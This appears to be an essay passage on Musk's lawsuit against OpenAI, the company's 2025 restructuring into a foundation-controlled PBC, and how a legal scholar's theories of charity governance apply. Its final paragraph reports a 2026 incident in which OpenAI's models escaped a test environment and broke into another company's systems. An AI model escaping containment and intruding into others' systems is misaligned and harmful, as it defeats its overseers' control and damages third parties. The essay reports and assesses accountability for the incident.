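In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion before trial. Musk had no formal gift agreement, only emails, which she found suggestive but insufficient. She called his chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up", which was too low for a preliminary injunction. But she wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause significant and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

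The judge wrote in a footnote to the order that Musk's standing as a settlor, the person who creates a trust, was sufficient on the trust claim for purposes of the motion. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* makes the same point. Musk lacked standing on other claims, including self-dealing. Some commentators still thought standing was the obstacle after the order, including Chan Loui, who said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that the problem was still whether Musk had standing to defend the public's interest.

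OpenAI (2025) raised the issue again in October, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the first argument in January 2026 and left the second for trial. She relied partly on a California case about a donor who had endowed a chair in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university took the money but failed to appoint a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost his rights by giving through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money donors give them. She reasoned that accepting this argument would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

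Her ruling favored donors more than Brakman Reiser's account of the law does, but the difference is small. Brakman Reiser accepts that a gift's terms can give a donor the right to sue over that gift. The two differ on how formal those terms must be and whether a donor can use them to challenge something as basic as a charity's nonprofit form.

The evidence about Musk's terms was mixed. In September 2017, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also reassured Musk, but wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.

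Other evidence weighed against Musk. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption did not disclose any agreement with him. None of the emails that the judge quoted in 2025 made open-source release a condition of his gifts, so his case was stronger on nonprofit status than on open source.

Even if Musk had clearly won on the terms of his donations, it would have been hard to decide how much of OpenAI those terms governed. By Leff's count, Musk gave about 29% of the $130 million that OpenAI raised in donations. Some of the other donors may have preferred a well-funded OpenAI to an open one. If Musk's conditions could govern the whole organization, he would have much of the power that Leff reserves for the directors. But if they governed only his $38 million, they would have little effect on a company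 worth hundreds of billions.

### The 2026 verdict and Leff's predictions

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted in the breach. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

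On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury unanimously found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and said substantial evidence supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped.

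The time limit for suing was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk filed in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI could cite a term sheet for the for-profit business that Altman had sent him in August 2018. Musk had also complained publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He answered that the change had been gradual and that he had not discovered its full extent until 2023. No evidence suggested that Altman had told him OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit.

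Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling on it.

Leff's forecast about the state-law claims is hard to judge. He wrote about the first suit, which Musk withdrew before any court could rule on its merits, and he is not known to have commented on the second. Musk lost the second suit, which also rested mainly on state law, but he lost because he had waited too long to sue, and Leff had not discussed the suit's central claim. That claim survived two attempts by OpenAI to have it thrown out, so it was stronger than a reader might expect from Leff's brief dismissal of the first suit.

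The verdict also leaves Leff's argument about open source untested. The judge thought a jury could reasonably find that Musk had attached an open-source condition to his gifts, but the jury never considered that question. If a court had found such a condition in a handful of emails, Leff would have been wrong that only the founding documents could contain it, though still right that Musk should have written it down clearly.

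A donor who wants a more reliable promise could sign a gift agreement that states the restriction and gives her the right to sue. Even this may fail, because courts do not always treat gift agreements as binding contracts, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*. The organization is promoting a model state law that would give donors a clearer right to enforce these agreements. Such a law would help with a specific condition, such as open-source release, but much less with a promise to benefit humanity, because a court would still have to decide whether the donor or the directors had the better interpretation of that promise.

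## What do Leff's arguments imply for OpenAI's conversion plan and its 2025 restructuring?

Leff appears to have published nothing about OpenAI's conversion plan or its 2025 restructuring, so his likely view of them has to be inferred from his earlier work. In 2015, he compared companies that have a social mission but no charity to supervise them with companies that have an independent charity inside them. OpenAI had to choose between these two kinds of business a decade later.

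### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI announced its plan in a blog post on the Friday after Christmas, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. The for-profit business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would give up control, take a minority stake and support charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

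OpenAI wanted to raise more money. According to the post, investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In April 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. According to Chan Loui, it might have to return $20 billion of that if the business did not become a fully for-profit entity by the end of the year.

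Chan Loui argues that the nonprofit would be abandoning its purpose, no matter how much money it received. A charity that wants to use existing assets for a different purpose needs a court's permission, and the attorney general takes part in the case. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court can allow the change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The assets must then go to a purpose reasonably close to the original one. For instance, money for smallpox patients might go to patients with another infectious disease, but not to an art museum.

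OpenAI could argue that its purpose had become impracticable because it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit kept control. Chan Loui replies that the purpose does not require OpenAI to be the first to build AGI, so the nonprofit could carry on with less money and at a slower pace. OpenAI also seems to have argued that only its activities would change, not its purpose, since the nonprofit would still help humanity by spending its share of the profits. Chan Loui thinks this could work for a charity with a general purpose, but the OpenAI nonprofit's main activity was overseeing how the company developed AGI, and grants to hospitals would not provide that oversight.

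Her reply about pace is less decisive than her point about oversight, because a developer that falls far behind may lose its influence over how AGI turns out. The mission therefore gave OpenAI a reason to raise capital, but OpenAI still had to explain why raising it required removing the charity from control.

### Benefit corporations and charities

Leff's 2015 article explains what the public would have lost. Benefit corporations, which include PBCs, were partly a way to avoid charity law. If such a company takes no money from charities, federal tax law treats it like any other business, and the ban on private inurement does not apply. Leff writes that, in return, the statutes generally require the company to measure its social impact against an outside standard, and some give certain stakeholders a right to sue. Delaware's statute has weaker safeguards. Chan Loui writes that a typical Delaware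 PBC is accountable only to its own board for how, or whether, it serves the public.

Leff returns to his stove example to show why a charity helps. He imagines a small investor who cares about poor households and is choosing between two projects. The "Cheap Stove Project" takes money from ordinary investors and from socially minded individuals like her. The Cookstove Project also has an independent charity as an investor. Leff thinks she should choose the second. The charity has more resources than she does to examine the terms and check the work, and she can infer from its presence that someone with nothing to gain thought the project worthwhile.

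Leff allows two exceptions. The charity doesn't help an investor who cares mainly about financial return. It is also unnecessary if a contract can define the social benefit precisely enough for investors to check it easily. Leff borrows the law professor Brian Galle's example of a company that promises not to kill dolphins, and suggests that a benefit corporation may suit such promises. A promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity is far harder to check, so his theory favors a charity in OpenAI's case.

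Under the December plan, a charity would still have owned shares in OpenAI, but it would have been a poor monitor because it would have depended on those shares to pay for health care and education. Like any shareholder, it would have wanted their price to rise. Leff warns that relying on another investor's supervision has no value if her interests differ from one's own. Someone worried about unsafe AI would have learned very little from a grant-making fund's ownership of OpenAI stock.

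However, Leff's principles do not rule out the plan outright. He thinks the law should let independent directors decide how to pursue a charity's mission. Such directors might sincerely believe that billions of dollars for medicine would do more good than control of OpenAI. The best answer in his own theory is that he would defer to directors only "as long as they control the venture". Once they had sold control, they could no longer make the decisions he trusts them to make.

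### The reversal in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, although the business would still become a PBC. Tech Brew (2025) attributes the change to Musk's lawsuit, a campaign by former employees and what Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, called "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general.

OpenAI's conversion plan raises doubts about Leff's reliance on independent directors to protect the mission with very little official review. Most of the directors were independent by OpenAI's own definition, yet OpenAI proposed to give up the nonprofit's control and retreated only after state officials and others objected. The directors may have thought the plan served the mission. Even so, the episode suggests that a charity this valuable needs an active attorney general as well as a disinterested board.

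Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter to the attorneys general, wrote that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. Its caution was reasonable because "control" could now mean less than before. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business through the general partner. In a corporation, a controlling shareholder normally elects the directors, who run the company and owe duties to it. In a public benefit corporation, those duties include weighing the shareholders' returns.

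### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that will give it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

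The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also keeps the safety and security committee, which oversees the whole enterprise and can halt a model's release, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and technical work on reducing AI's risks.

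The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to challenge the deal if OpenAI met a list of conditions, which runs to twenty paragraphs according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The most important condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensure that the charity's assets serve their intended purpose, and OpenAI committed to staying in California.

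The safety condition is the kind of explicit restriction that Leff thought Musk should have obtained from the start. It is also harder to remove than a clause in the charity's articles, because OpenAI made the promise to a state official who can enforce it.

The deal also gave investors ordinary shares while letting the foundation keep the power to choose the board, which it would have lost under the December plan. OpenAI was still able to prepare for a public offering, and in June 2026 it said it had confidentially filed for one, as Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reported. OpenAI may have needed conventional equity, but evidently it could get it without the charity giving up the right to appoint directors.

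### Was 26% a fair price?

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2024 listed net assets of about $14 million. That figure cannot have reflected what the nonprofit gave up, which was its right to all the profits left after investors reached their caps, so a stake of $130 billion is not necessarily the extraordinary gain it seems by comparison.

The value of that right depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If the company paid out $600 billion over its lifetime, the charity would get nothing under the old structure and $156 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would get $9 trillion under the old structure but $2.6 trillion from its stake. The charity would get the same amount either way if the company paid out about $1.35 trillion. So the exchange is good for the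 charity if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but bad if AGI is as profitable as OpenAI's founders thought it might be. The warrant makes up some of the difference, but only after a tenfold rise.

Thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* estimates the nonprofit's loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate depends heavily on how likely the most profitable outcomes are, which nobody knows. Leff handles this kind of uncertainty, as he does with the stove project, by asking whether the people who approved the bargain stood to gain from it.

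By that standard, the procedure was fairly good. OpenAI says the directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But they were negotiating under a deadline that could cost the company $20 billion, and OpenAI had accepted that deadline when it took the money in April.

The new arrangement eases Leff's worry that a charity's subsidy could end up as investors' profits. All shareholders in OpenAI Group hold the same type of stock and gain in proportion to their holdings. If the charity subsidized the investors, it did so mainly once, in the exchange itself.

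### The control test and corporations

It is harder to say whether the foundation satisfies the control test, because the IRS developed the test for partnerships and limited liability companies taxed as partnerships. Tax law treats a partner as carrying on the partnership's business, which is why the hospital ventures could endanger a charity's exemption. But a corporation is a separate taxpayer, so its business does not normally count as its shareholders' own.

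Leff notes in his 2015 article that the IRS uses "joint venture" broadly, and he quotes a treatise that extends it to any arrangement with a comparable sharing of benefits and burdens. That definition might cover a charity-controlled PBC, but no ruling or court decision appears to settle the question. Jones raises the same uncertainty in *Enterprise Foundations*, a post about charity-owned businesses, when he asks whether a tax-exempt parent must use its control of a taxable corporation to serve its exempt purpose.

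If the test does apply, the foundation's 26% stake should not be a problem, since the test is about who makes the decisions and the foundation appoints the whole board. The foundation could even sell that stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that its power over the board comes from a special Class N share, which it would keep.

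In 2024, Leff said the control test was why OpenAI's lawyers had put independent directors unambiguously in charge. If the test does not apply, federal tax law may no longer give OpenAI that reason. The foundation's control would then rest on the company's own governing documents and its promises to two states.

### One group of directors, two boards

At first, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance".

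Before 2025, a single board also governed the whole enterprise, but it had one overriding duty, to the charitable purpose. Most of the foundation's directors now have a second duty, to a company with shareholders. Suppose the company must decide whether to sell a medical model at a high price or offer it cheaply in poor countries. This is probably not a safety decision, so the company's directors may give weight to investors' returns. If they choose the high price, the foundation can replace them, but those same directors would hold most of the foundation's votes on whether to do so.

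Not For Private Gain made the same distinction in its November 2025 assessment. It judged that profit was subordinate to the mission in every decision under the old structure, but that under the new one this was true for decisions about safety and security, and "otherwise no". Leff's ideal is a board that has a duty to pursue the mission and the final say on how to do so. OpenAI comes close to that on safety but falls well short of it on prices, access and the openness of its models.

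Sitting on both boards does not by itself give a director a financial interest. OpenAI describes all the foundation's directors except Altman as independent, though critics dispute its definition of the word. Applying Leff's test would also require knowing how the company pays its directors. If it paid them partly in shares, as many companies do, they would have a financial interest in most of their decisions.

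The foundation itself has a large financial interest in OpenAI. A 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost it $13 billion, more than half of its initial $25 billion commitment. A director who votes to delay a model may not gain or lose any money herself, but she could reasonably see the delay as taking money from medical research. Leff's theory is about people who might enrich themselves, and it offers little guidance when supervising a business may reduce a charity's own grant budget.

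If the foundation sold most of its shares, it would reduce this conflict and still keep control through the Class N share. Bracy thinks this possibility raises questions for the Securities and Exchange Commission, since public investors would own a company whose board answered to an organization with little money at risk. Leff is less likely to object, because he wants people without a financial stake to make the final decisions.

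Another objection is that the charity's power is mostly symbolic. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that directors who represent the public lack the financial leverage and organizational resources of those who side with investors. That fairly described the board in November 2023. A foundation worth $130 billion can afford its own lawyers and technical experts, but they would make little difference unless the foundation's directors were willing to challenge the company's board, which is made up mostly of the same people.

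### The foundation's tax status

Some commentators thought the restructuring had turned the OpenAI Foundation into a private foundation, a type of charity that typically gets its money from a few sources and faces stricter rules. Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the foundation is therefore exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be roughly $6.5 billion a year on assets of $130 billion.

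Private foundations also face a near-total ban on transactions with insiders, even on fair terms, which resembles the strict rule that Leff proposed in 2015. But they generally cannot own more than 20% of a business, counting their insiders' shares, and that limit could have forced the foundation to give up shares or voting power. Leff would probably accept the looser tax status if the foundation needed it to keep control.

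Critics quoted in the Chronicle compare the foundation unfavorably with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. That foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. The comparison suggests that a charity can control a very valuable corporation without having nearly all its directors also sit on the corporation's board.

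### The first year

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped organize the open letter, called the loss of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI "poignant" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, recorded a week after the deal. He also credited the attorneys general with winning major concessions and thought the outcome would depend a good deal on how the two boards behaved.

OpenAI committed to adding, within a year, a second foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Christiano's appointment adds expertise that Leff's financial test does not measure, but those nine directors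 can still outvote the other two.

In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of her study of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lévesque (2026) reports that corporate structures meant to protect a public mission cannot withstand financial pressure, especially before a public offering. OpenAI's history supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Its structure gave way in 2023 and nearly did again in 2024, but the second time the attorneys general saved part of it.

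The safety commitments faced their first major test in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the foundation is accountable for how OpenAI handled this, because decisions about testing and supervising models, and about when to resume training, fall within the one area where the nonprofit kept full control. The incident does not prove that OpenAI broke a commitment, because a diligent committee can still misjudge a new model. Leff's approach would put more weight on when the committee learned of the danger, whether it considered stopping the work, and whether anyone took the cost to shareholders into account.
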